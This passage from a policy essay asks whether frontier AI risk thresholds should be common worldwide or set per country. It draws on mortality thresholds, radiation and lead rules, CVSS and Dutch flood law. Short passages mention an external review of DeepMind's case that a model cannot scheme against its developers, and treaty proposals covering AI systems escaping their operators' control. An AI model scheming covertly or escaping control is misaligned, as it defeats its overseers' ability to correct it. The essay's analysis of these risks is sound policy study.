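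A rough calculation shows how much the choice of rule mattered. If the survey rates held for a million displaced people, about 41 of them died each day, whereas 19 would have died at the residents' rate. Over six months, the difference is about 4,000 deaths, enough to meet the "thousands over months" threshold in Ireri and colleagues' definition.

A threshold for each world region would not have solved the problem, because a context can be too large for its average to describe the people most at risk. A toolkit from the aid organization CARE (2017) puts the emergency level at 0.9 for sub-Saharan Africa and 0.3 for the Middle East and North Africa, each about twice the regional average. The rate among Maiduguri's displaced people was less than half the African threshold, but it would have counted as an emergency in the Middle East.

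The doubling rule fails where many people die even in normal times. A country with a baseline of 0.6 deaths per 10,000 people per day would have to reach 1.2 before the rule applied, while one with a baseline of 0.2 would have to reach only 0.4. For young children, Sphere says that where the baseline death rate already exceeds the emergency threshold, waiting for it to double "would be unethical". A relative rule therefore needs a fixed limit alongside it, much like the repair to the GDP rule above.

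For AI, the equivalent mistake would be to measure added harm against the harm a country already suffers. A country with frequent cyberattacks would then have to suffer more additional attacks than a safer one before the increase counted as severe. The 5% rule avoids this because it compares losses with output rather than with the usual level of losses.

Weissman suggests using a worldwide benchmark of 0.5 deaths per 10,000 people per day to compare crises, while keeping a local threshold for each one. Aid workers can also correct a bad threshold more easily than AI evaluators can, because they count deaths that have already happened and can check again the following week, whereas evaluators have to predict the harm before a model is released.

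### Safeguards that depend on local institutions

*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) gives a reason to treat contexts differently even if everyone agrees on how large a loss is severe. Orembo, who works for Research ICT Africa and serves on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, argues that common safety instruments, such as risk tiers, transparency reports and voluntary commitments, assume working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity and internet connections, and a press and civil society able to expose failures. These conditions allow a company's disclosures to have consequences, so the same instrument may achieve little where they are missing.

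Medical translation shows how this could happen. Orembo cites an international scientific panel's finding that machines had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. Suppose a developer reports that its model makes such errors in a particular language. In one country, journalists publicize the report, a regulator orders hospitals to stop using the model, and injured patients sue. In another, nobody has the money or authority to do any of this. The developer has been equally open in both countries, but patients in the second are still at risk.

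Weaker institutions raise $P_c$ in the earlier equation even if the model and the attackers are the same. This matters most when a developer decides whether to release a model with its safeguards in place. Orembo gives examples of the problem but does not measure how much protection is lost.

She also wants evaluators to consider harms that Ireri and colleagues exclude. Her examples include credit-scoring systems that shut informal workers out of finance and automated welfare systems that offer no appeal. She calls such harm "slow violence", and most of it would fail the suddenness test. A country that set its own threshold could include it, perhaps by limiting how many people a system may wrongly deny benefits each year. However, the country could not determine whether it had met that limit by testing whether a model can build weapons or break into networks.

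Orembo thinks it is unrealistic for each of Africa's 54 countries to build its own advanced evaluation institute, and prefers a regional one under the African Union. She does not propose a separate threshold for each country.

For some risks, the relevant context may be a sector rather than a country. In the law dissertation *Legally Mandated Pre-Deployment Evaluations*, Gitau (2025), one of Ireri's co-authors, argues that the law should require context-specific tests before advanced AI enters African clinical medicine. A model might misunderstand a patient's language or miss a dangerous interaction between a prescribed drug and a traditional remedy. Its training data may also include too little about African genetic diversity and neglected tropical diseases. But Gitau observes that in most of the infrastructure sectors African governments prioritize, the likely AI risks closely resemble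 those elsewhere. Gitau's argument therefore supports separate medical tests more strongly than separate rules for everything a model can do.

Separate thresholds could also be more permissive. A clinic without a doctor may gain more from an imperfect model than a well-staffed hospital would, so its government might set a higher $T_c$. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million initiative to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary healthcare clinics in Rwanda and other African countries, partly to relieve shortages of health workers. Ireri and colleagues mention the initiative to show why local conditions matter for safety, not to argue for looser limits.

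## The case for one threshold, set by the most vulnerable contexts

Under this position, every context would have the same threshold, and conditions among the least protected people would determine it. Think tanks, UN officials and AI researchers have asked for a common threshold, but none of the proposals discussed below would base it on the most vulnerable. Writers who explain why poorer countries face more danger don't propose a threshold. This section therefore reconstructs the position by combining arguments from both groups.

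### Why the level should be common

Without a common threshold, companies can treat similar capabilities differently, as happened with two models released in April 2026. Anterola and colleagues describe how OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" for cyber capability, added safeguards and opened a trusted-access program. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same simulated attack more often, but it crossed no threshold because Anthropic had none for cyber. Anthropic limits access to advanced capabilities through identity checks and monitoring in its Project Glasswing, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, though no rule required it to. Comparing the two companies' thresholds would not have shown which model was more capable. Under the common floor that Anterola and colleagues propose, both models would have triggered stronger safeguards.

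Outsiders also struggle to check a developer's safety claims when they don't know what harm the developer means. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reviews Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, or covertly work against its developers. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers wrote their own definition, drawing on New York's law and a British government scale: more than $1 billion in economic impact, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. A reviewer who used OpenAI's definition, set at thousands of deaths, might accept an argument that these reviewers would reject.

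A common threshold also stops developers from gaining by choosing lenient rules. Anterola and colleagues expect a company with weak thresholds to pressure its competitors to match them. The same could happen between countries. If Kenya barred a model that its neighbors allowed, the developer could launch it next door, and Kenya would lose investment while still being exposed to much of the harm. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) name competition between states as one reason to prefer international agreements to national rules. They add that AI harms cross borders and the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably require cooperation.

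Before the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, *AI risk thresholds*, a paper from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), urged governments to agree on common international thresholds, as they have agreed on standards for nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. Governments would begin with interim thresholds for abilities such as self-replication or helping to make biological agents, and an upper limit on the computing power used in training. Experts would later turn these into numbers where possible. Each country would have its own regulator and could adapt its institutions to local circumstances.

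CFG also suggests that a country could admit a model without further checks if another country with adequate AI laws had declared it low-risk. This would spare developers repeated tests, but it could spread a mistake. Suppose British regulators judged a model low-risk because British hospitals could contain an outbreak, and Malawi admitted the model on that basis. The British measurement of the model's ability would still be correct, but the model might not be low-risk in Malawi. Countries could safely rely on each other's decisions only if the common threshold accounted for conditions in places like Malawi.

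### Proposals that leave the level open

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, called for a global compact on extreme AI risks in its July 2026 report *The Essential Convergence*. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, lists the four dangers the compact covers: cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and AI systems that escape their operators' control. The compact would apply extra scrutiny to models trained with at least $10^{26}$ to $10^{27}$ computing operations that also show abilities well beyond those of earlier models. NUS Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* describes the compact as a light framework of shared definitions, minimum safeguards and collective responses.

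The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set much lower limits, from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ operations. Some add a second limit, above which only an international laboratory could develop a model, and a third, above which nobody could. The lowest limit is 100,000 times lower than the bottom of the Strategic Foresight Group's range, so people who agree that there should be a common limit can still disagree enormously about where to set it.

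A training run uses the same number of operations wherever the model's users live, so computing power is easy to compare across countries but does not measure how well those users can cope with harm.

UN officials have also called for common rules. In September 2026, human rights chief Volker Türk asked for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). In November, Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate its risks (Xinhua, 2026, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*). He wants governments to create a multilateral framework by next year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). Outside government, signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines want clear and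 verifiable thresholds for "universally unacceptable risks", as Jackson and colleagues note.

The word "universally" makes agreement easier, but it could leave out losses that only some countries can survive. GCSP similarly appeals to the few outcomes that would be catastrophic for all the major powers at once, and a cyberattack that ruined Barbados would not be among them.

Governments don't agree on the dangers either. Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, observes that developed and developing countries see the risks of AI very differently. Scholefield and colleagues leave labor markets and global inequality out of their review because the treaty proposals don't directly apply to them, although many poorer countries might consider both high priorities. At a UN summit in Barbados in November, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said small states often cannot influence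 rules that concern them, according to UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules*. A common threshold could therefore reflect conditions in the countries with the most power to negotiate it.

### Why the level should follow the least protected

Many people in AI governance want societies to become more resilient, because dangerous models will probably appear even if regulators try to prevent them. Hospitals can prepare for outbreaks, and power companies can strengthen their networks. If these preparations work, a country can accept a more capable model at the same level of risk. But when a company releases a model worldwide, better hospitals in Ohio don't protect patients in Niger.

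In the two-country example used earlier, the capability threshold is level 3 in the well-protected country and level 2 in the poorly protected one. If the well-protected country improves its defenses enough to cut its risk tenfold, its threshold rises to level 4. If both countries adopted that threshold, the poorly protected country would face a one-in-100 yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people, which is 100 times the risk it tolerates. A shared threshold based on the best-protected countries can therefore become more dangerous for other countries as the best-protected ones improve their defenses.

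Poorer countries can't easily build the same defenses as quickly as richer ones. Ireri and colleagues report that only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization considers 4.45 necessary for universal health coverage. A failure in one system can also spread to others, as when a power cut closes a clinic. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) found concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8% of the African states it measured, and no dedicated AI safety institute in any. It calls for policy to focus on the human rights of the people most vulnerable to AI's social and economic harms. That is close to the value judgement behind a threshold set by the most vulnerable contexts, though the paper proposes an African safety institute,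 public education, an early warning system and a yearly forum.

Some defenses spread quickly. Once a company has fixed a software flaw, every hospital that installs the fix is safer, and governments can buy security services from foreign firms, although they may come to depend on those firms. The gap in protection may therefore close faster for cyberattacks than for epidemics, where defense depends on clinics, sanitation and supply chains. Poorer countries also differ greatly. India can build defenses that the Democratic Republic of the Congo cannot, and a region with few computers and few skilled attackers may see little cyber misuse even if its systems are weak. The resilience argument gives a good reason to expect unequal protection, but it doesn't measure how large the inequality is.

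OpenAI already gives some thought to society's defenses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes the company's warning that a new biological agent could cause millions of deaths "with few available societal safeguards". If no country has a vaccine or treatment, rich and poor countries differ less in vulnerability than they do for a known disease that good hospitals can treat. A threshold based on the most vulnerable contexts might therefore change OpenAI's High biological level, which concerns known threats, more than its Critical level, which concerns new ones.

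### What Abungu and colleagues add

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) covers harms beyond those to hospitals and power grids. It describes six ways that future AI able to do economically valuable work at least as well as people could harm countries in the Global South. Such AI could take away jobs, make wars more destructive, strengthen authoritarian governments, manipulate people, push aside local cultures, or cause mass deaths because developers failed to give it the right goals.

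For most of these dangers, they identify a local weakness that would make the harm worse. Many countries already have armed groups that could acquire AI weapons from foreign governments, smugglers or the commercial market. Surveillance is more dangerous where courts are corrupt and data protection laws are missing or unenforced. In surveys they cite, people in several developing countries also report greater trust in AI, which could make manipulation easier.

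They doubt that national governments can protect their people alone. As of late 2024, they knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its society, and people can get around a national block. They therefore urge countries in the Global South to appoint expert groups and form coalitions to put pressure on AI companies and Western governments while companies are still developing the technology. This supports intervening at the source, before release, where a common threshold would apply.

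They also give a moral reason to protect the most vulnerable. They write that mass deaths are bad anywhere, but particularly unjust in the Global South when caused by a technology that the Global North built mainly for its own benefit. This argument is strongest for countries that gain little from the model.

Only some of the six dangers support a lower capability threshold. Companies in rich countries could use AI to replace call-center workers in poorer ones, even if the model were unavailable where those workers live. A common threshold could prevent this only by keeping the model from everyone, which would mean barring AI because it does useful work cheaply. An uncontrollable system could cause mass death in every country, so an ordinary common threshold might suffice for that danger. Armed conflict and manipulation support a lower threshold most clearly, because the same ability can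 do more damage where armed groups are active or institutions are weak.

Abungu and colleagues describe possible risks and base their argument on predictions about future systems. They acknowledge that the Global South includes more than 130 diverse countries. They respond to the objection that armed groups there may lack the knowledge and computing power to use advanced AI weapons, mainly by pointing to outside suppliers and falling costs. They make a plausible case that harm would be unequal, but they don't estimate how much lower a safe capability level would be.

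### How radiation and air-quality rules protect people at greater risk

Regulators have long protected people who face more risk than average. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice many governments follow, recommends a limit of 1 millisievert a year for the public's exposure from planned activities such as running a nuclear plant. To check whether a plant meets the limit, assessors estimate the dose to a "representative person", defined in the ICRP's 2007 recommendations as someone whose dose is representative of the more highly exposed people in the population. Near a particular plant, this person might be a child who drinks milk from a neighboring farm.

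If assessors calculate a range of doses, the ICRP advises them to choose the representative person so that someone picked at random has less than about a 5% chance of receiving more. It also warns against basing the estimate on one person's extreme habits, so the representative person isn't the most exposed individual imaginable.

American air-quality rules also consider the people most sensitive to a pollutant. The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". The Senate committee behind the 1970 law wanted the limits to protect people with asthma or emphysema in their daily lives, but not intensive-care patients who depend on a controlled indoor environment. It told regulators to consider a representative sample of the sensitive group rather than a single member.

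The EPA's 1978 limit for lead in air shows how a number can be derived from such a rule. The agency chose young children as the sensitive group and treated 30 micrograms per deciliter as the highest safe level of lead in a child's blood. It calculated that if the typical child's level were 15, 99.5% of children would be below 30. Sources other than air, such as food, accounted for about 12, which left 3 for air. Each microgram of lead per cubic meter of air added about 2 to the level in a child's blood, so the EPA set the limit at 1.5 micrograms per cubic meter. That limit applied throughout the country, including in towns with few children. In 2008, after evidence of harm at lower levels, the agency cut it to 0.15.

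Anyone setting an AI threshold in the same way would have to consider both vulnerability, as the EPA does with sensitive groups, and exposure, as radiation assessors do. The EPA could measure lead in children's blood, but AI evaluators have few comparable measurements of how a model's ability results in harm.

Radiation rules also give some support to local thresholds. The dose limit is the same for everyone, but each plant has its own representative person, so a remote plant may be able to release more radiation than a plant beside a town. Applied to AI, this approach would set the same tolerated risk everywhere but let the capability threshold vary by place. Radiation practice supports a common capability threshold only if developers can't confine a model's effects to the places where it is safe. For a model whose effects reach the whole world, the representative person would live where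 protection is weakest.

### Why a small economy's dollar figure would not work worldwide

If regulators applied the $41 million threshold for São Tomé and Príncipe to losses anywhere, many ordinary cyberattacks would count as severe. MGM Resorts, an American casino company, estimated that a single attack in 2023 cost it about $100 million. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, which is $41 million about every 43 minutes. The estimate's 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

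Such a threshold would also fail to distinguish between models. In an illustrative estimate by Anterola and colleagues, public access to a model at the level of Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in damage. A model that caused a thousandth as much would still add $68 million, so both would exceed a yearly limit of $41 million. To stay within that limit, the developer of the stronger model would have to cut exposure to about 0.06% of its public-access level.

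The mistake is to combine the world's losses with a small country's ability to absorb them. In the notation used earlier, with $T$ as the tolerated probability shared by every context, the mistaken rule is

$$P_{\text{world}}(K, \min_c H_c) \leq T.$$

It limits the chance that a model causes the smallest country's severe loss somewhere in the world. A better rule limits the chance that each context suffers its own severe loss:

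$$P_c(K, H_c) \leq T \quad \text{for every context } c.$$

For example, suppose a model adds a 50% yearly chance of a $41 million cyberattack somewhere, but only a one-in-20,000 chance of a loss that large in São Tomé and Príncipe. If the tolerated probability is one in 10,000, the model fails the mistaken rule but passes the better one in that country. A more capable model that raised the chance there to one in 2,000 would fail both. The better rule can therefore distinguish the two models, and it doesn't count a costly attack on an American casino against either of them in São Tomé and Príncipe.

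Regulators would have to count losses by where people suffer them rather than where the attack takes place. An attack on a foreign bank could stop payments in São Tomé and Príncipe without compromising any computer there. Regulators would also need a local estimate of probability, which is harder to make than a global one because a small country has far less data.

### Which context is the most vulnerable?

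No agreed method exists for finding the most vulnerable context, which can differ from one hazard to another. Estonia, which runs most public services online, might lose more from a cyberattack than a poorer country where people pay in cash and clinics keep paper records. Election manipulation could do the most harm where political violence is common. Ireri and colleagues think hazard, vulnerability and exposure can interact in a nearly inexhaustible number of ways.

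Separate thresholds for each hazard solve part of this problem, because the level for biology could be based on one country and the level for cyber on another. But regulators would still have to compare how vulnerable countries are to each hazard. A country with weak hospitals but a scattered rural population might be safer in an epidemic than one with better hospitals and crowded cities.

The common threshold also depends on how small a context can be. If regulators moved from countries to provinces and then to villages, they would probably keep finding less protected places, and the threshold would keep falling. Conditions in one village without a clinic could eventually determine which models the whole world may use, and people elsewhere could lose large benefits as a result.

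Choosing the lowest of many uncertain estimates also makes the threshold too strict. Suppose 190 countries all have a true capability threshold of level 3, and each country's estimate has a 5% chance of coming out at level 2 by mistake. If the errors are independent, there is a more than 99.9% chance that at least one estimate is too low, which would set the common threshold at level 2 even though no country needed it. Correlated errors would make this less likely, but adding countries would still tend to lower the threshold.

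Radiation and air-quality rules avoid the worst of these problems by protecting a defined group instead of searching for the most vulnerable person. AI regulators could likewise choose a reference group for each hazard, such as countries with fewer than two health workers per 1,000 people for biological risks. They could base the threshold on typical conditions in that group, with a safety margin for uncertainty. A single bad estimate would matter less, and researchers could debate the choice of group openly.

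However, the ICRP's 5% rule would be a poor way to choose the reference group. Five percent of the world's population is about 400 million people, so regulators who ignored the most vulnerable 5% could leave out every small island state and several larger countries, even though the threshold is supposed to protect these places. For a hazard that could ruin a whole country, the reference group would have to include small states, however few people they have.

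## The case for shared measurement with local limits

People who disagree about how many thresholds to have can still agree on how to test a model. Testers everywhere could measure its abilities and safeguards in the same way. Each country or sector would then make its own decision based on the results and an estimate of its own vulnerability. A common minimum standard would apply to everyone, but any country or sector could set a stricter one.

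No one seems to have proposed this whole arrangement for frontier AI, so this section builds the case from existing work. Anterola and colleagues provide a common minimum, but only for companies. The rule that counts a loss of 5% of GDP as critical could define the local loss limit. Other researchers have begun to work out how to assess a society's defenses.

In the notation used earlier, let $K_0$ be the capability threshold that the common minimum sets for everyone. The threshold that applies in context $c$ is then

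$$\min(K_0,\ K_c).$$

Under this arrangement, measurements remain comparable across countries and only the verdicts lose comparability. Regulators in different countries could rank models in the same order and reuse each other's tests. If they reached different decisions, they could trace the difference to their estimates of local danger or to the risk each tolerates. This also avoids the danger in CFG's proposal for mutual recognition, because a country could accept another's measurement without accepting its verdict.

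### One test result, two decisions

Suppose testers run a model, with its safeguards on, against a standard simulated hospital network, and it breaks in on 2% of attempts. Two countries receive this result, and both expect criminals to use the model for 50 attacks a year that would not otherwise happen. Both assume real attacks succeed as often as simulated ones. In country A, hospitals have backup systems, so a successful attack has a one-in-20,000 chance of killing at least 100 people. In country B, few hospitals have them, and the chance is one in 2,000.

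| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in the shared test | 2% | 2% |
| Expected successful attacks a year | 1 | 1 |
| Yearly probability of at least 100 deaths | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Tolerated yearly probability | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Decision | Allow release | Require stronger safeguards |

Both countries can also express their limits as success rates on the test. On these figures, A could accept a rate of up to 4% and B a rate of up to 0.4%. If the developer improves its safeguards and the rate falls to 0.3%, both countries can allow release without either designing its own test.

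A common minimum standard could bar every country from accepting a success rate above 3%. A would then have to reject a model that scored 3.5%, even though the model met A's own limit. The standard would not affect B, whose own limit is much stricter. But if B had never made a local estimate, only the 3% limit would apply there, and B would admit the original model and face five times the risk it tolerates.

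### Indicators of a society's defenses

Country B's estimate is the hard part. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to begin making such an estimate. It adapts methods that governments and disaster researchers use to judge how well a society would withstand a shock, and sorts the evidence into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as poverty, weak public services or heavy reliance on digital systems. Coping capacity covers what helps people respond immediately after a shock, such as emergency services and stockpiles of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures that make harm less likely or less severe, such as training security workers or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

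Each group has a list of indicators, which are measurable stand-ins for things no one can observe directly. Hospital beds per person stand in for the capacity of the health system, and internet use for dependence on digital services. The prototype covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It leaves out loss of control over AI because the definitions needed to assess a society's capacity to handle it are still underdeveloped.

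Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could use the results to choose evaluations, risk thresholds and safeguards for different jurisdictions. A developer might give less priority to a model with some ability to attack computers where cyber defenses are strong, and set the model to refuse more requests where they are weak. This resembles the local part of the mixed design, but the proposal doesn't include a common minimum.

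A test of the prototype on Australia used public data. Australia has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. About 30% of businesses with ten or more employees had experienced cyberattacks, compared with an average of about 20%. Some indicators conflicted. Australia ranked in the top tier of an international cybersecurity index, yet only 15% of Australian government entities met the required security practices in 2024. Some of the stand-ins were also weak, such as using the number of software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub to represent the supply of security professionals.

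The exercise identified improvements Australia could make, including larger medical stockpiles and better government cybersecurity. It did not show whether Australia was resilient enough, because Gandhi and colleagues had no baseline, either a defined ideal or comparable scores for other countries. They also did not try to calculate an overall score. Setting a threshold would be harder still, because someone would have to turn data on hospital beds and security practices into a probability of severe loss. In the example above, the verdict depends on whether a successful attack has a one-in-20,000 or a one-in-2,000 chance of causing mass deaths, and none of the indicators gives that figure. Australia is also an easy case, since its government publishes a lot of data.

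A local estimate can also go out of date as people come to depend on the model. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to companies that offer AI agents, with Microsoft as the test case. It argues that companies make society more vulnerable as they spread a product, especially when customers build it into critical infrastructure. Companies can also reduce the danger by giving customers tools that detect failures quickly. A hospital system that coped well with a model's failures at launch might cope badly two years later, once staff depended on the model. Regulators would therefore need to repeat the estimate after release.

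### Zones and deployment environments in Shanghai's framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, include context differently. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework analyzes each danger by its deployment environment, the source of the threat and the ability that enables it. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies this approach to 18 models. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line marks a concrete scenario that could contribute to one.

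The two lines create three zones. Developers may deploy a model in the green zone routinely, with continuous monitoring. In the yellow zone they must strengthen safeguards and control deployment, and in the red zone they must suspend development or deployment until they have reduced the risk. The yellow line comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposes it as an early warning. Models below it would need only basic tests, while those above it would need more rigorous assurance.

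None of the 18 models crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattack. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. The researchers could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. They tested only models available by 10 July 2025, so the results don't cover the two April 2026 models that completed a simulated network attack. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published version 1.5 of the assessment in February.

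The researchers use the deployment environment to help construct threat scenarios, but their summary of results gives one zone rating for each test, with no separate ratings for different countries. A developer reading that a model is in the yellow zone for persuasion would not learn whether it was more dangerous before a tense election in Kenya than in Norway. The only test without a zone rating examined whether several AI agents would cooperate to commit fraud. The researchers assigned no zone because they could not assess the danger from the relationship between a model's capability and its risk alone. For dangers like that, most of the assessment would have to be done locally, even with a shared capability score.

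### Severity when the victims are vulnerable

The mixed design also needs a way to rate the same event as worse when it happens to people with less protection. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases. Under the criteria, five cases warranted escalation, two warranted a lesser alert, and three were discarded.

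Gomez and colleagues' severity scale has five levels, and a case escalates on severity grounds from level 4. The scale worked poorly for two cases. In one, thousands of people used Grok's AI image generator to make sexualized images of others without consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. In the other, OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Both cases reached level 3 in several categories of harm, but the scale had no way to combine categories. Gomez and colleagues report that both cases escalated once they assessed the individual events as a group, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that neither reached level 4 on the numerical scale.

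They also argue that the severity of an incident should depend on who it affects. A fake sexual image of a child is legally different from one of an adult, and a chatbot that encourages delusions is more dangerous to someone who already has psychosis. Developers already try to predict users' ages and detect signs of mental illness, but they don't use this information to assess incidents. Gomez and Machado conclude in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that "no practical mechanism yet exists" for adjusting severity for vulnerable populations. They focus more on users than on countries, but adjusting severity for a whole country would require even more information.

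Gomez and colleagues left the deployment environment out of their criteria because none of the fields they compared uses it when first sorting incidents. But people who rate software flaws have a formal method for adjusting severity to local conditions, and there is evidence about its use.

### A local score that most users skip

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, is very close to shared measurement with local limits. Its base score describes qualities of a flaw that are the same for every user, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network. An optional environmental score adjusts the result to a particular organization, because the same flaw might matter little on an isolated laboratory computer and a great deal on a hospital's patient-record server.

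*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 196 CVSS users. The answers, published as *CVSS – Main Survey – Results*, include how each respondent's workplace mainly uses the base score and how the respondent thinks people should use it.

| | What workplaces do | What respondents think is right |
|---|---|---|
| Use the base score without adaptation | 108 | 52 |
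| Adapt it to the local environment, with or without an adjustment for time | 51 | 97 |
| Adapt it for time only | 14 | 16 |
| Other answers | 23 | 31 |

Only about a quarter of workplaces used the local part, although about half of respondents thought they should. One likely reason for the gap is that the National Vulnerability Database, run by the American standards agency NIST, publishes a base score for each flaw, while an organization has to work out the environmental score itself. The survey dates from about 2021, so habits may have changed since.

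Skipping the local part would matter less if people treated the base score only as a measure of severity. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk", but 110 of the 196 respondents worked in places that used it to assess risk. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* still includes a reminder that base scores alone lack information about where the software runs.

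The shared part was less consistent than its designers intended. When 97 respondents scored the same flaw in a Cisco product, 25 rated it medium, 52 high and 20 critical. Nine months after the main survey, 59 participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave a different severity rating. Local conditions also affected the supposedly universal score. Under the instructions, users should judge a flaw's impact by a reasonable worst case, but 121 of the 196 said they usually imagined a realistic scenario, which could include the characteristics of their own company.

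AI testers can avoid some of this inconsistency, because software can count how often a model completes an attack. They would still have to agree on choices such as how much computing power the model may use. Wunder and colleagues found that 80% of respondents considered CVSS useful, even though 85% thought it inconsistent. Its history suggests that a shared score can spread widely even if only a minority of users adjust it to local conditions.

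The base score assumes the worst case, so a company that skips the environmental score tends to err on the side of caution. An AI capability threshold that assumes hardened targets underestimates the risk where defenses are weak, so skipping the local estimate there would be more dangerous.

### Dutch dikes

Dutch flood law requires different dike strengths in different places, but it sets the same basic level of protection for everyone who lives behind the country's main flood defenses. Since 2017, the Netherlands has aimed to reduce each of these residents' yearly chance of dying in a flood to no more than one in 100,000 by 2050.

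Simplified, the calculation is short. Let $p$ be the yearly probability that a dike fails and floods the area behind it, $m$ the share of people present who would die, and $e$ the share who would leave in time. The dike must satisfy

$$p \times m \times (1 - e) \leq \frac{1}{100{,}000}.$$

If a fast, deep flood would kill 1% of the people present and no one could leave beforehand, the dike may fail no more than once in 1,000 years on average. If a slower flood would kill 0.2% and half the people could leave, a dike that fails once in 100 years would be enough. People in both places have the same protection, but the first place needs a dike that is ten times less likely to fail.

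That limit is a minimum. The government set stricter standards where economic damage or the chance that many people would die at once justified them. The failure probability at which dike managers must start planning improvements ranges from one in 300 to one in 100,000 a year. For the dike beside the Borssele nuclear power plant, it is one in a million.

The earlier Dutch standards also varied by place, but they mostly specified the water levels that dikes had to withstand. Before the reform, engineers calculated the actual risk of flooding in the same way across the country and found relatively high risks along the big rivers, an inequality that the old standards had partly hidden. Progress since then has been slow, with more than 1,000 kilometers of dikes still to be strengthened, and no major dike failure has tested the new system. The Dutch experience is therefore good evidence that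 a government can run such a system, but weaker evidence of how many lives it saves.

The Netherlands also has advantages that an international AI agreement would lack. One parliament sets the rules for the whole country, and the national government and regional water boards share the cost of the dikes. Dutch engineers have centuries of experience with floods, whereas AI evaluators have almost no record of severe losses from which to estimate $m$.

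### Keeping the local part in use

The main difference between the two systems is that a company can use a CVSS base score without the local part, whereas a Dutch engineer can't apply the one-in-100,000 limit without first estimating how many people a flood would kill in a particular place. An AI agreement could copy the Dutch approach by defining its common minimum standard as a limit on risk instead of ability. It would fix $T_0$, the highest yearly probability of severe loss that any context may accept, and a country could choose a lower limit. In the earlier example, a $T_0$ of one in 10,000 would have required country B to examine its hospitals before it admitted the model, which the common 3% limit on the success rate did not require.

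Even a compulsory estimate can become a formality. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), a paper on how institutions prepare for AI failures, warns that without steady funding, monitoring systems decay into occasional check-ins that give no early warning. A country might fill in its indicators once, before a summit, and then reuse them for years.

If a country's estimate is missing or outdated, regulators could assume by default that the country is as vulnerable as the reference group for that hazard, unless it provides recent evidence that it is safer. A missing estimate would then lead to more caution. But this would place the strictest limits on some countries merely because they can't afford the research, and some of them may need the model most. An agreement that used such a default would also need to include funding for local assessments.

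The common minimum could also become the only standard in practice. Once a model meets it, the developer can advertise the model as internationally approved, and a small country that asks for more may not get the product. Lawmakers may converge on one standard even without that pressure, as New York did when it moved to California's model, though that change made the threshold for deaths and injuries stricter. Many governments may never use their right to go further, so how well a common minimum protects vulnerable countries depends heavily on where negotiators set it.

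Setting the minimum in terms of risk would reduce this danger but create an opportunity to cheat. A government eager to attract an AI company could appear to meet the limit by overstating how well its hospitals would cope. Other countries would therefore need to be able to inspect the local estimates as well as the test results.

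## Can a model be kept to the contexts where it is judged safe?

A model can harm a country even if its developer withholds it there. Criminals abroad can use the model to attack the country's banks, and some residents may reach it through a foreign account. Leakage is the share of the harm from full release that still occurs in a context when the developer withholds the model there. It ranges from 0, when withholding the model prevents all of that harm, to 1, when it prevents none.

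### How much leakage a country can tolerate

The figures in this example are invented. Full release of a model would cause expected harm of 0.2 a year in context A and 2.0 in context B, and each context accepts at most 1.0. Judging separately, A admits the model and B refuses it. B then suffers 2.0 times the leakage, so its refusal keeps it within its limit only while leakage is at most one half. In general, if $D_B$ is the harm to B under full release and $M$ is its limit, the leakage $\ell_B$ must satisfy

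$$\ell_B \leq \frac{M}{D_B}.$$

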